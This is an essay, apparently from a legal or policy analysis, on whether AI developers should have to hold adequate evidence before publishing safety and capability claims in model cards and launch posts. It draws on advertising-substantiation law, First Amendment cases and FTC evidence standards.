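# Requiring Proof Before Publication: Substantiation Duties for AI Safety and Capability Claims

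## What a duty to substantiate AI claims requires

A substantiation duty is a legal duty to hold adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. The United States, Canada and New Zealand all apply one to advertising, and regulators have used it against businesses including a phone company and a seller of hair-loss treatments. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also publish factual claims about what their models can do and how dangerous they are, and people outside the company can seldom repeat the tests behind those claims. A substantiation duty might improve these claims, or it might mostly reduce their number.

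### Four duties on one sentence

Suppose a developer releases a model with a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, and the card includes the claim "The model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons." A legislature worried about such claims could choose among four quite different rules.

The most familiar rule forbids developers to publish false claims. Canada's *Competition Act* (1985), for example, bans representations to the public that are "false or misleading in a material respect". Under such a rule, a developer can comply by guessing correctly, without any testing, and may be liable for a false claim even if it tested carefully.

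Under a substantiation duty, before a developer publishes a claim that its model gives "no meaningful help", it must have tests of that particular model that are good enough to support the claim. The next paragraph of the Canadian Act works this way for claims about a product's performance. The seller needs "an adequate and proper test" and must prove that it had one. Lawyers call this burden of proof a reverse onus, because ordinarily the challenger would have to disprove the claim.

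Under a disclosure duty, the developer must publish its test results, and what it claims about the model hardly matters. If the developer tested the model on questions about growing pathogens and the model beat most virologists, the model card must report that, even if it conflicts with the developer's claims. A disclosure duty alone does not require anyone to run a test, though a legislature can add that requirement.

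Under an approval duty, a developer must submit a claim and its evidence to a regulator and wait for approval before publishing it. Many countries regulate medicine labels in roughly this way, and a manufacturer cannot add a new use to the label until the drug regulator has agreed to it.

A substantiation duty requires holding proof of a claim before publishing it. It is easy to confuse with the separate ban on false statements, because the same statute often contains both. The two rules differ when a claim is true but was published without proof, or is false despite the evidence held for it.

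| Duty | The sentence is true, but nobody tested it | The sentence is false, though good tests supported it | Does silence satisfy the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not say it if it is false | No breach | Breach, unless the law excuses reasonable mistakes | Yes |
| Hold proof before saying it | Breach | No breach | Yes |
| Publish test results | No breach, as there are no results to publish | No breach, if the results are public | No |
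| Get approval before saying it | Breach, without approval | No breach, if the regulator approved it | Yes |

A developer can always satisfy a substantiation duty by not making the claim. It can satisfy a ban on false statements the same way, but it has little reason to do so if it is confident the claim is true. Under a substantiation duty, a confident developer still needs evidence before it publishes.

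### Why a true claim can break the duty

The plainest statutory wording is in section 12A of New Zealand's *Fair Trading Act 1986*, under which a trader must have reasonable grounds for a claim when making it, "irrespective of whether the representation is false or misleading". A separate section covers false claims.

The best real case comes from Canada. Chatr Wireless, a mobile phone company in the Rogers group, advertised "fewer dropped calls" than two named rivals in four cities. According to York University's case comment *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Chatr Wireless Inc* (2014), the Commissioner of Competition accused the company of making a false claim and of failing to test it first. The court rejected the first accusation, largely because tests done after the advertising confirmed the claim, but it still found against Chatr for failing to test beforehand. Chatr had argued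 that it could infer the result from its own network's technology and that its rivals' network problems were public knowledge. The court rejected these arguments, as Chatr had a way to test its network and had chosen to advertise without using it. In February 2014 the court ordered a penalty of C$500,000.

In its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave one reason to penalise a company even if its unsubstantiated claim turns out to be true. An objective claim also implies to buyers that the seller has a reasonable basis for it (the US test for whether the evidence was adequate), and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. On this reasoning, the untested sentence about biological weapons may be true of the model and still mislead readers about the developer's evidence.

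The Canadian court reasoned that an unverified claim exposed the market to the risk that it was false, even though this one was true. That argument is, if anything, stronger for claims about biological weapons than for claims about dropped calls. A customer who changes phone company because of a false claim can change back, but a developer that has released a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) usually cannot recall them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in proposing a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities.

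For the same reasons, the developer must have adequate evidence when it publishes the claim. Suppose it publishes on 1 March after running only a short in-house quiz. In May, an outside laboratory completes a careful trial, finding that people using the model plan an attack no better than people using a search engine. If the quiz was inadequate, the developer breached its duty on 1 March, and the May trial does not undo the breach.

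The May trial may still affect enforcement. The FTC thinks it is often inappropriate to bring a case over a claim that later evidence has proved true, and it may frame a narrower order if such evidence emerges during litigation. It will also consider what the May trial reveals about the quiz, such as whether models that fail it really are of no help. But it will not accept the trial in place of evidence the developer never had. In the Chatr case, the court criticised the C$5 million to C$7 million the Commissioner had sought because the figure ignored the later tests, among other things. So a company whose unsupported claim turns out to be true will probably be treated more leniently than the law on paper suggests. A company deciding whether to publish cannot count on that leniency, though, because it does not yet know whether its claim is true.

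A duty to substantiate also requires more than having some evidence. The law firm Simpson Grierson describes the case of Ashley & Martin, which repeatedly claimed between 2016 and 2021 that its hair-loss treatment had a 98% success rate. As evidence, the company gave New Zealand's Commerce Commission a 2007 satisfaction survey of 109 customers and clinical results from 1999 for ten customers. A developer that reused an old model's test results in a new model's card would invite a similar objection.

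### What developers publish, and who relies on it

Mitchell and colleagues devised the model card at Google in 2019, and it is now close to universal. Some developers call it a system card or a safety card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found cards for 498 and safety-specific fields for 376.

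Developers also publish evaluation reports, safety frameworks and launch posts. An evaluation report describes how someone tested a model for a particular capability or risk and what they found; government testing institutes publish these too. A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities the developer would consider dangerous and what it would do if it found them. A launch post announces the model to customers and the press, and tends to repeat the card's best figures without the card's qualifications.

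All of these documents contain two kinds of claim. A capability claim states that a model can do something, or does it at a stated rate, such as solving 80% of the problems in a test. A safety claim states that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that a safeguard works, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. The sentence about biological weapons is a safety claim because it denies a dangerous capability. The same test results can be used for both kinds of claim, and a developer may well want a high score for the launch post and a low one for the safety section.

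Customers rely on these documents, and the US government is now formally one of them. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructed federal agencies to request model, system or data cards whenever they invite bids to supply a language model. OMB expects the cards to include summaries of training, identified risks and mitigations, and scores on standard tests. OMB was concerned with political bias and factual accuracy rather than weapons, but its instruction makes the card part of the purchasing process. OMB also told agencies to identify the relevant information requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment.

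Investors have reason to read the cards too. When Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, it listed cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons among the technology's risks, as UA.News reported in *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. A reliable statement that the current model gives no meaningful help with either is worth money to an investor trying to price that risk. Researchers and governments use test results for a different purpose. McCaslin and colleagues argue that outsiders need the evidence to avoid too much or too little caution, and to prepare for dangerous capabilities before they arrive.

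Few of these readers can check what they read. New Zealand's Commerce Commission, in *If you can't back it up, don't say it* (2018), uses the term "credence claims" for statements that buyers cannot verify themselves, such as "free range" or "organic", and considers proof particularly important for them. The biological weapons sentence is an extreme credence claim. Ordinary customers lack the expertise to test it, and the developer has a legitimate reason to withhold some details of its tests, because those details could help an attacker.

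### What existing law already requires

General advertising law already requires advertisers to substantiate their claims, and AI products are not exempt. In its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, the FTC says it is unlawful to make an objective product claim without a reasonable basis at the time, and it expects scientific evidence for claims about a product's safety features. New Zealand's Fair Trading Act expressly counts computer software as goods.

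The FTC has applied the duty to AI. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) describes the agency's case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found 53% accuracy on general content. The proposed order bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. In October 2026 the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly cover marketing materials as well as security incidents and safeguards (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The subpoenas demand documents and do not establish that either company made an unsupported claim.

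No statute appears to impose a substantiation duty specifically on model cards. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 comes close. It requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which they can do in a model card. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Evidence would help a developer show that a mistaken statement was reasonable, but the section doesn't expressly require developers to have evidence before making a statement. A prosecutor might borrow the FTC's argument that an untested claim misleads readers by implying that evidence supports it, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that argument under the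 California wording.

A duty to substantiate can also apply only when a regulator asks for proof. Australian law worked this way when New Zealand was considering its own rule, according to a paper from MBIE, New Zealand's business ministry. Making an unsubstantiated claim was not itself an offence, but ignoring a notice from the regulator demanding proof was. This gives the regulator much of the same information as a duty to hold proof before publication, without punishing a trader whose unsupported claim turns out to be true.

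### Two predictions

One prediction is that a substantiation duty will lead firms to test more and exaggerate less, so that readers see fewer inflated claims and better evidence for the rest. A developer that wants a claim about biological weapons in its model card, because customers or investors value it, would have to pay for tests that support it. A rival that would otherwise have made the claim without evidence would also have to test or leave it out.

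The other prediction is that careful firms will say less. Suppose a developer has tested its model and believes the sentence. Its lawyers point out that the sentence brings in little revenue, that a regulator might find the tests inadequate, and that the company would have to defend them. They suggest saying instead, "We evaluated the model for biological risk in line with our framework." That wording is safe from challenge but tells readers nothing useful. This is withholding, which includes blurring a statement as well as deleting it. Meanwhile, a developer that ignores legal risk keeps its bold sentence. Large companies may be especially cautious because they have to expect large penalties. The Chatr court took the Rogers group's finances into account when it set the penalty.

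Counting claims before and after a law will not settle which prediction is right, because both allow for a fall. The duty is supposed to eliminate unsupported claims. The worry is that well-supported claims will disappear too, and detecting that requires some knowledge of the evidence firms held but did not publish. Vague wording is also poor evidence of the duty's effect, because developers have other reasons to be vague. Chae and colleagues found safety sections full of general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested the model, even though no substantiation duty was aimed at model cards.

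A third factor, whether an accepted test exists, probably matters a great deal. For a claim that a product treats a serious disease, the FTC requires at least one human clinical trial and lists the features it must have, including randomisation and statistically significant results. The trial may be ruinously expensive, but the seller knows what evidence is required. Chatr was in a similar position, since phone companies already measured dropped calls by driving around with test equipment.

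A developer that makes a claim about its model and biological weapons has no established testing standard to rely on. The FTC requires claims about safety features to have evidence of a type "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results", but it is not obvious which profession would judge tests for biological weapons risk. McCaslin and colleagues call the testing of dangerous capabilities an emerging discipline and report that it lacks widely used standards even for documentation. Crowell & Moring told clients in 2025 that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing. Canada's Competition Bureau expects tests to reflect real-world use of a product, but nobody can lawfully test under real-world conditions whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

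A developer that doesn't know which tests a regulator will accept as adequate can spend heavily on testing and still not know whether the results will protect it legally. That uncertainty makes the tests worth less to the developer but no less expensive, so leaving the claim out becomes the cheaper choice. A regulator could remove the uncertainty by naming an adequate test in advance, but developers would then have good reason to run that test and little reason to run a better one.

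## Which statements in a model card the duty reaches

A court has to decide whether the duty applies to a statement before it asks whether the developer's tests were good enough. A model card can run to hundreds of pages and mix test scores with research findings, predictions and the developer's views about acceptable risk. In the United States, whether the duty applies depends on three questions, all shaped by the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

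### Three questions before the evidence

A court starts by asking whether the statement is commercial speech, a category that covers advertising and receives weaker protection than political or scientific speech. The clearest examples only propose a sale, but less direct promotion can also qualify. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom maker wanted to mail pamphlets about contraception and venereal disease. The pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. The Supreme Court held that these features together made the pamphlets commercial speech, though no single one was enough.

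*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a think tank's submission to the FTC, argues that an economic motive is essential and that the agency has no power over speech without one. The Court in *Bolger* was less strict and declined to say that every feature must be present. The disagreement matters little for most model cards, because the developer sells access to the model that the card describes. The product and the motive are therefore easy to show, and the parties would argue about whether the card is an advertisement.

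The court then asks whether the statement is a factual claim. Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, isn't specific or measurable enough to prove false. Szóka and colleagues count as puffery both OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" and xAI's description of its Grok model as "truth-seeking". Opinions get similar protection, but a company can't turn a fact into an opinion by adding "we believe". As the Supreme Court explained in a 1990 libel case, someone who says "in my opinion John Jones is a liar" accuses Jones of lying just as plainly as someone who leaves out "in my opinion".

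Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect a buyer's choice. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because a business is unlikely to promote something buyers don't care about. Szóka and colleagues argue that this presumption fails when the government made the company speak, for example as a condition of a federal contract. If they are right, a developer could contest whether claims in a card are material if it published the card only because a law or contract required one, though the regulator could still try to prove that buyers cared.

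### From launch post to research paper

The case for coverage is strongest for a benchmark score in a launch post. "Our model solves 80% of the problems in this coding test" is a measurable claim about a product, made to people who might buy it. The joint *Comments* (2026) from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation endorsed the FTC's cases over companies' claims about AI text detectors, facial recognition and weapons scanners, and called such cases the correct scope of the agency's authority. The same filing urged the FTC to withdraw a proposed policy on the accuracy of AI outputs.

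The same score in a model card is probably covered too, though a developer has a stronger case against coverage because it could argue that the card is technical documentation for researchers. But customers use cards to choose between models, and the launch post usually links to the card. A ruling on a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data also supports coverage. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) extracts the ruling, *X.AI v. Bonta*, in which Judge Jesus Bernal concluded that the summaries were likely commercial speech because they help the public decide which model to use. A test score helps with that decision at least as much. But the ruling was preliminary and concerned what a state may make developers publish, so it supports coverage of voluntary statements only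 by analogy.

Even a model card that falls outside the duty can become evidence against a launch post that falls within it, if the card reports a weak result and the post a strong one. The lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that opponents may compare a company's transparency reports with what it tells customers and investors.

A risk judgement is harder to classify. Suppose the card describes the model's biological risk as "low". If the developer's safety framework defines "low" as scoring below a set level on named tests, the description is a factual claim that the test results could contradict. If staff reached the judgement by weighing test results, safeguards and the likely skill of attackers, it looks much more like opinion.

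An opinion can still mislead readers about its basis. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court imagined a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An investor could reasonably expect that it had. Similarly, a reader who sees a risk described as "low" in a model card would expect the developer to have tested the model. On this reasoning, a regulator has a decent case that the developer needed to run some tests before publishing the word, but a poor case that it must prove the risk is low.

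A recent climate ruling makes even the decent case less secure. California had required large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and, under a separate law, their climate-related financial risks. On 9 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states let the state require figures for a company's own emissions and purchased energy. It held that the risk reports were likely unconstitutional because they called for predictive and subjective judgements, which it treated as noncommercial speech. A developer that chooses to use the word "low" to win customers is in a different position, because no one requires it to do so. But if a court also treated voluntary risk judgements as noncommercial speech, a duty to substantiate them would face strict scrutiny, a constitutional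 test that laws rarely survive.

The case for covering forecasts is weak unless they promise buyers a result. No test available today can prove a statement like "we expect our safeguards to remain effective as attackers improve", and courts usually treat such statements as opinion or puffery. But Public Knowledge and its co-signatories list the FTC's case against Air AI, which concerned claims about what customers could earn with its conversational product, as a proper one. A developer that told hospitals its model would halve their diagnostic errors within a year would also be promising buyers a result.

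The last kind of text is an evaluation paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. If the researchers have no stake in the model, the paper lacks the economic motive and is not an advertisement, so the duty almost certainly does not reach it. A developer's paper about its own model discusses a product and has an economic motive, but the developer can cite a court decision about medicine for premature babies in its defense.

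### When a company quotes its own research

ONY and Chiesi sold competing lung surfactants, substances that help premature babies breathe. Chiesi paid for a database comparing the products and hired doctors to present results from it. In 2011 the doctors published an article in the *Journal of Perinatology* reporting that treatment with ONY's product was associated with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death than with Chiesi's. Chiesi and its American distributor, Cornerstone, promoted the finding in a press release and marketing materials. ONY sued for false advertising, alleging that the doctors had left out data on how long babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that the babies given Chiesi's product were healthier to begin with.

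In *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case before trial. Judge Lynch reasoned that a conclusion on an unsettled scientific question is legally closer to opinion than to fact, even though experiments could in principle verify it. He added that other scientists can criticise or repeat the study, and that judges are poorly equipped to referee. The court protected conclusions drawn from genuine data on subjects of legitimate scientific disagreement, if the article describes its data and methods accurately. It also protected companies that distribute excerpts that do not mislead readers about the article's conclusions. The court said the case would have been harder if ONY had alleged that the marketing misstated the article.

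A developer's paper on whether its model helps people build biological weapons clearly concerns a subject on which experts disagree. A benchmark score by itself, such as 80 correct answers out of 100, is a count rather than a subject of expert disagreement, although scientists may well dispute what it shows about the model's abilities.

The requirement to describe data and methods is harder to meet for developers that keep test details secret for security reasons. Lynch relied on other specialists being able to assess the conclusions from the published account, so the court's reason for protecting a paper is much weaker if the paper omits what they would need. The lack of peer review on arXiv may also count against the developer, since Lynch stressed the role of peer-reviewed journals. The law professor Tushnet (2013) noted in *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act*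 that some of the opinion's language might limit the ruling to claims made to specialised audiences.

The following year the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states refused to extend *ONY* to ordinary marketing. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), two companies had published a journal article on plastics that release oestrogen-like chemicals, and had suggested in a sales brochure that Eastman's plastic released them. Eastman sued over the marketing but not the article, and won. The court held that a scientific debate does not protect product claims aimed at customers. In *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving “Scientific Debates”*, the lawyer Morrison wrote that *ONY*'s central holding was sound but its sweeping language was open to misuse.

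Suppose a developer's paper reports a trial with 60 volunteers, finds no statistically significant benefit from using the model and warns that the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Under *ONY*, the developer can probably repeat that finding in its launch post if it includes the warning. If the post instead announces that "research proves the model is safe", it misstates the paper and loses the protection. Most real marketing would quote the finding accurately but omit the warning. *ONY* does not settle whether that would be protected, and *Eastman* suggests that the developer could lose such a case.

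Claims to have proof are especially open to legal challenge. Szóka and colleagues describe the FTC's case against Agora Financial, which sold a book about diabetes. The court would not apply the evidence standard for health products to the book's advice, because Agora sold no treatment. But it let the FTC challenge advertisements that called the book's method "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, when there was no evidence that anyone had tested it. A developer is more open to challenge than Agora because it sells the product its claims describe.

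*ONY* was also a dispute about whether a conclusion was wrong. A regulator enforcing a substantiation duty would ask whether the study was good enough to support the advertisement, and a developer could reply that judges are no better at assessing a study's quality than at deciding whether its conclusion is right. The reply has some force, because ONY's complaint about the missing hospital data was a complaint about the quality of the study. The regulator's best answer is that it judges only what the company told customers about its evidence, not the paper itself.

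### Kasky v. Nike

In the 1990s, campaigners accused Nike of buying shoes from Asian factories that underpaid and mistreated their workers. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors that the factories paid workers in line with local law and protected them from abuse. Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued in 1998 under California's laws against false advertising and unfair competition. He did not claim to have lost any money himself, but California then allowed anyone to bring such a case on the public's behalf.

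Two lower courts rejected the suit because they saw Nike's statements as part of a public debate. In May 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. It set out a test with three parts:

- The speaker is in business, or speaks for someone who is.
- The intended audience is actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters who are likely to pass the message on to them.
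- The message makes factual claims about the speaker's products or operations, in order to promote sales.

Nike's letters met all three. The court did not decide whether Nike's statements were false and sent that question back for trial.

This test covers model cards more easily than *Bolger* does, because a court need not find that the card is an advertisement. Journalists and reviewers read cards and report the results to customers, so even a card written for specialists may have the audience the test requires. The developer's best defence would be that it published the safety section to inform researchers and governments, not to promote sales.

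The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, held oral argument, and in June 2003 dismissed the case without deciding it. The parties settled that September. Nike admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. Nike also announced that the California ruling had led it to withhold its corporate responsibility report for 2002 and to continue limiting its public appearances in the state. It had published its first such report in 2001, and it published another in 2005 that named more than 700 supplier factories.

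Nike withheld a report it had planned to publish and gave legal risk as the reason. But Nike had spent years arguing that the ruling would silence companies, so it had an interest in appearing to be silenced. Outsiders also could not tell whether the report contained well-supported claims or the kind the law was meant to stop.

Nike may have resumed reporting in 2005 because lawsuits had become less likely, rather than because its fear had worn off. The California test was still in force, but in November 2004 the state's voters had restricted private suits under these laws to people who had lost money or property, which would have ruled out a plaintiff like Kasky. One company's response also doesn't show how common the reaction is, especially under a substantiation duty, since Kasky accused Nike of making false statements and no one had asked it to show that it held proof beforehand. A substantiation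 duty could produce more silence than Nike's case, because a company can breach it with a true statement, or less, because a company with good tests knows it has a defence.

### Compelled speech and burdened speech

Companies make two separate constitutional objections to laws about technical claims: that the state is forcing them to speak, and that it is making voluntary speech too risky.

The first applies mainly to laws that require publication. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain that courts apply a lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, when a law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Courts have recently read "uncontroversial" strictly, striking down required cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate, two chemicals whose dangers scientists dispute. A law that dictated what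 developers say about a disputed AI risk could fail in the same way, so Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to demand facts rather than judgements.

Judge Bernal applied a stricter test to California's training-data law, asking whether it directly advanced a substantial interest and required no more than necessary. He refused to block the law but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the appeals court to use a more lenient test. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position at the November 2026 hearing.

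A substantiation duty avoids most of this objection because a developer can always stay silent. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories consider benchmarks too unreliable for the government to require their publication today, but they think benchmarks could be used to substantiate claims that developers already make voluntarily. They point out that this use compels no new speech.

The second objection is more serious for a substantiation duty. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made taxpayers prove they had not advocated overthrowing the government. The Court reasoned that people who have to prove their speech is lawful will avoid much speech that is lawful. Putting the burden of proof for safety claims on developers places them in the same position, and uncertainty about which tests count makes the problem worse.

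The government's usual reply is that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. This argument is stronger against a claim that testing has contradicted, such as Workado's, than against one that is true but untested, because in the second case the government must first persuade the court that the claim misled readers by implying evidence. Even if it succeeds, a court may limit the remedy. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington gave no protection to a juice company's deceptive health advertisements, but it struck out a requirement for two clinical trials before any future disease claim because the FTC had not justified demanding more than one. The same court ruled in *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) that regulators should consider whether a disclaimer would cure a poorly supported health claim before they ban it. A developer could cite that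 ruling to argue for a right to publish "our tests found no meaningful help, but they were small and no outsider has repeated them".

When the Supreme Court first extended First Amendment protection to ordinary advertising, in 1976, it gave two reasons why regulation was unlikely to silence honest advertisers. Advertisers can check claims about their own products more easily than a reporter can check the news, and they need advertising to make a profit. Both reasons apply to a benchmark score in a launch post, but they apply poorly to the safety section of a model card. The developer may have no reliable way to check whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, and it could delete its claim about that risk without losing many sales.

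## How regulators judge whether evidence is good enough

Once the duty applies to a statement, a regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough. In the United States, the method comes from a 1972 case about advertising for a sunburn treatment.

### The Pfizer factors

Pfizer advertised a sunburn remedy called Un-Burn on television and radio, claiming it anaesthetised nerves and stopped pain fast. The company had injected the product into guinea pigs and tested its effect on bacteria, but had not tested whether it relieved sunburn pain in people. Its marketing director relied on the medical department's assurance that the two active ingredients worked, a review of the medical literature, and competitors' similar claims for similar products. FTC staff brought a complaint, arguing that only adequate and well-controlled scientific tests could support such claims.

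Shaheen, Mudge and Russell (2011), in *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?*, reprint the opinion in which the Commission decided the case. It ruled that making a product claim without a reasonable basis is unfair to consumers and to competitors. A manufacturer can test a product once, with staff and equipment it already has, whereas every customer would have to repeat the work, often for a purchase too small to justify it. Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, later described it as a cost-benefit analysis with a sliding scale. What counts as a reasonable basis depended on five factors:

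- the type of claim and how specific it is
- the type of product
- the possible consequences if the claim is false, such as injury or property damage
- how far consumers rely on the claim
- what kind of evidence would be adequate, and how easily the company could get it

The Commission still dismissed the complaint against Pfizer. It found that Pfizer had not shown a reasonable basis for its claims, but the staff bore the burden of proof and had not shown that Pfizer lacked one. The staff had insisted that only controlled tests would do, so they had hardly addressed whether the medical literature might be enough. The Commission gave Pfizer no credit for a controlled trial that the company had commissioned after the case began.

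Several of the Commission's remarks about Un-Burn apply fairly directly to AI models. It gave no weight to competitors' advertisements, so a developer couldn't defend a claim in its model card by pointing to the same claim in a rival's. It also asked whether evidence about each ingredient held for the finished mixture, and for different types of skin. A developer that tests its model and its safety filter only separately leaves a similar gap. The Commission also thought that a written report of the evidence, prepared in good faith before marketing, would have done much to show a reasonable basis, but Pfizer apparently hadn't written one.

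The FTC began reviewing its substantiation programme in March 1983 and published the resulting policy statement the following year. The statement lists six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing proof, and the amount of proof that experts in the field consider reasonable. The 1972 list did not include the benefits of a true claim. This factor gives the regulator a reason to ask for less proof, because a requirement that no company can afford to meet would remove true claims along with false ones. The statement gives no formula for weighing the factors. Under the statement, approval by an industry's self-regulatory group does not automatically protect a company, so a seal from an association of AI developers would not be enough on its own.

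### Claims to have proof

The six factors apply when an advertisement does not indicate how much evidence supports it. If an advertisement states or implies a particular level of proof, which lawyers call an establishment claim, the advertiser must have that level of proof. Judge Srinivasan (2015) explained in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* that the evidence required depends on how specific the claim is. A company that advertises "two clinical trials show" must have two clinical trials that support the claim. A company that says only "medically proven", or implies it with pictures, must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

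A company may need more evidence to say that a claim is proven than to make the claim itself. Under the FTC's *In the Matter of Sterling Drug, Inc., et al* (1983), the maker of Bayer aspirin needed two well-controlled clinical tests to advertise that its painkiller was proven superior to others, but only a reasonable basis to say that it was superior.

An advertisement can mention a study without making an establishment claim. Srinivasan distinguished between advertisements that describe research in enough detail for readers to judge it and those that present the results as convincing evidence that the product works. A model card that explains its test in full is therefore in a safer position than a launch post that reports only the score.

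### Competent and reliable scientific evidence

The FTC defines a reasonable basis as "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health and safety, and for many claims about how well a product works. According to Shaheen and colleagues, this means tests, research or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The definition does not name clinical trials or any other method. Randomised trials became the norm for many health claims because specialists accept nothing else for those claims.

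A standard that defers to experts is hard to enforce when the experts disagree. In 2007 the FTC accused Lane Labs of breaking an earlier order by selling a calcium supplement and a male fertility supplement without competent and reliable evidence. At a five-day hearing in 2009, the FTC's experts objected that some of the company's studies had too few participants, some used rats, and some tested products with different inactive ingredients. They added that studies showing denser bones did not establish that the supplement reduced fractures, as advertised. The company's experts answered each criticism. The judge found only a difference of opinion among credible experts and refused to hold the company in contempt. In 2010 an appeals court sent the case back for a more detailed review of each claim.

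The FTC responded by writing more precise orders. For certain claims, its 2010 settlements with the supplement company Iovate and with Nestlé required at least two human clinical trials, conducted independently by different researchers on the advertised product or an essentially equivalent one. Lane Labs could not have relied on rat studies under that wording. Shaheen and colleagues, then lawyers at a firm that advises advertisers, thought such precision was harmless for claims that are almost never true, such as "lose weight while you watch TV". For claims that could be true of some products, they feared it would suppress accurate information and do little more to prevent deception.

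### How many studies, and of what kind

A court considered that worry in a case involving the juice company POM Wonderful. The company and its owners had spent more than $35 million on over 100 studies, but it advertised the favourable results and left out others. In one small study, a measure of artery thickening fell by up to 30% in ten patients who drank the juice for a year. Two later randomised trials, with 73 and 289 participants, found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning those trials.

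POM did something similar with a study of erectile dysfunction that used two questionnaires. A validated questionnaire with 15 questions showed no significant benefit, while an unvalidated one with a single question came close to showing a significant benefit. POM's advertisements reported only the single-question result. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it ran several safety tests and published only the most flattering one.

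To decide what kind of study POM needed, the FTC first established that its advertisements claimed the products treated, prevented or reduced the risk of particular diseases. It then heard from medical researchers, who testified that specialists would require randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials before accepting such claims. Some of POM's experts disagreed. The appeals court declined to choose between the two sides, because the law required it to accept the FTC's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them.

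POM also objected that trials were too expensive and sometimes impractical. Srinivasan answered that POM could make a weaker claim if it clearly disclosed the limits of its research. A statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have been enough, but words such as "promising" and "preliminary" were not, because readers could take them as praise.

The court struck out the FTC's two-trial requirement partly because the agency's own experts had wanted two trials for the heart disease claims but accepted one for prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. It also reasoned that a single large trial might convince every specialist in a field, in which case a two-trial minimum would keep useful information from the public. Srinivasan did not rule out requiring two trials where there is a particular reason to do so. Comparisons between painkillers had justified the requirement in the past, partly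 because reports of pain are so subjective.

### Testing the 99% refusal claim

Suppose a model card states, "In our tests the model refused 99% of requests for help with biological weapons." The developer's staff wrote 1,000 such requests, and the model refused 990 of them.

The regulator would first consider what readers would take the sentence to mean. Literally, it means that these tests took place and produced this result, which is a specific establishment claim that the developer can support with its records. But many readers would also take it to mean that the model refuses nearly all such requests in ordinary use, and some would conclude that the model is useless to an attacker. Sayyed (2026) argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC needs outside evidence, such as consumer surveys, before it holds a company to an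 implied meaning that is not reasonably clear from the words. The ordinary-use meaning is probably clear enough without a survey, but the claim that the model is useless to an attacker might need one. The six factors then help determine how much evidence the ordinary-use meaning requires.

The **type of claim** calls for strong evidence. The sentence concerns safety, and its exact figure suggests careful measurement.

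The **type of product** is harder to classify. People use a general-purpose model mostly for harmless work, but the *Pfizer* opinion treats potentially hazardous products as a separate category, and the claim being assessed is about the model's most hazardous use.

The **harm if the claim is false** could be very large. A company building a chatbot on the model might read the card and decide it doesn't need its own filter, and the chatbot might then help someone plan an attack. Most of the victims would never have bought the product or read the card. The *Pfizer* opinion gives personal injury as an example of harm without limiting it to buyers, so the regulator could reasonably count their injuries.

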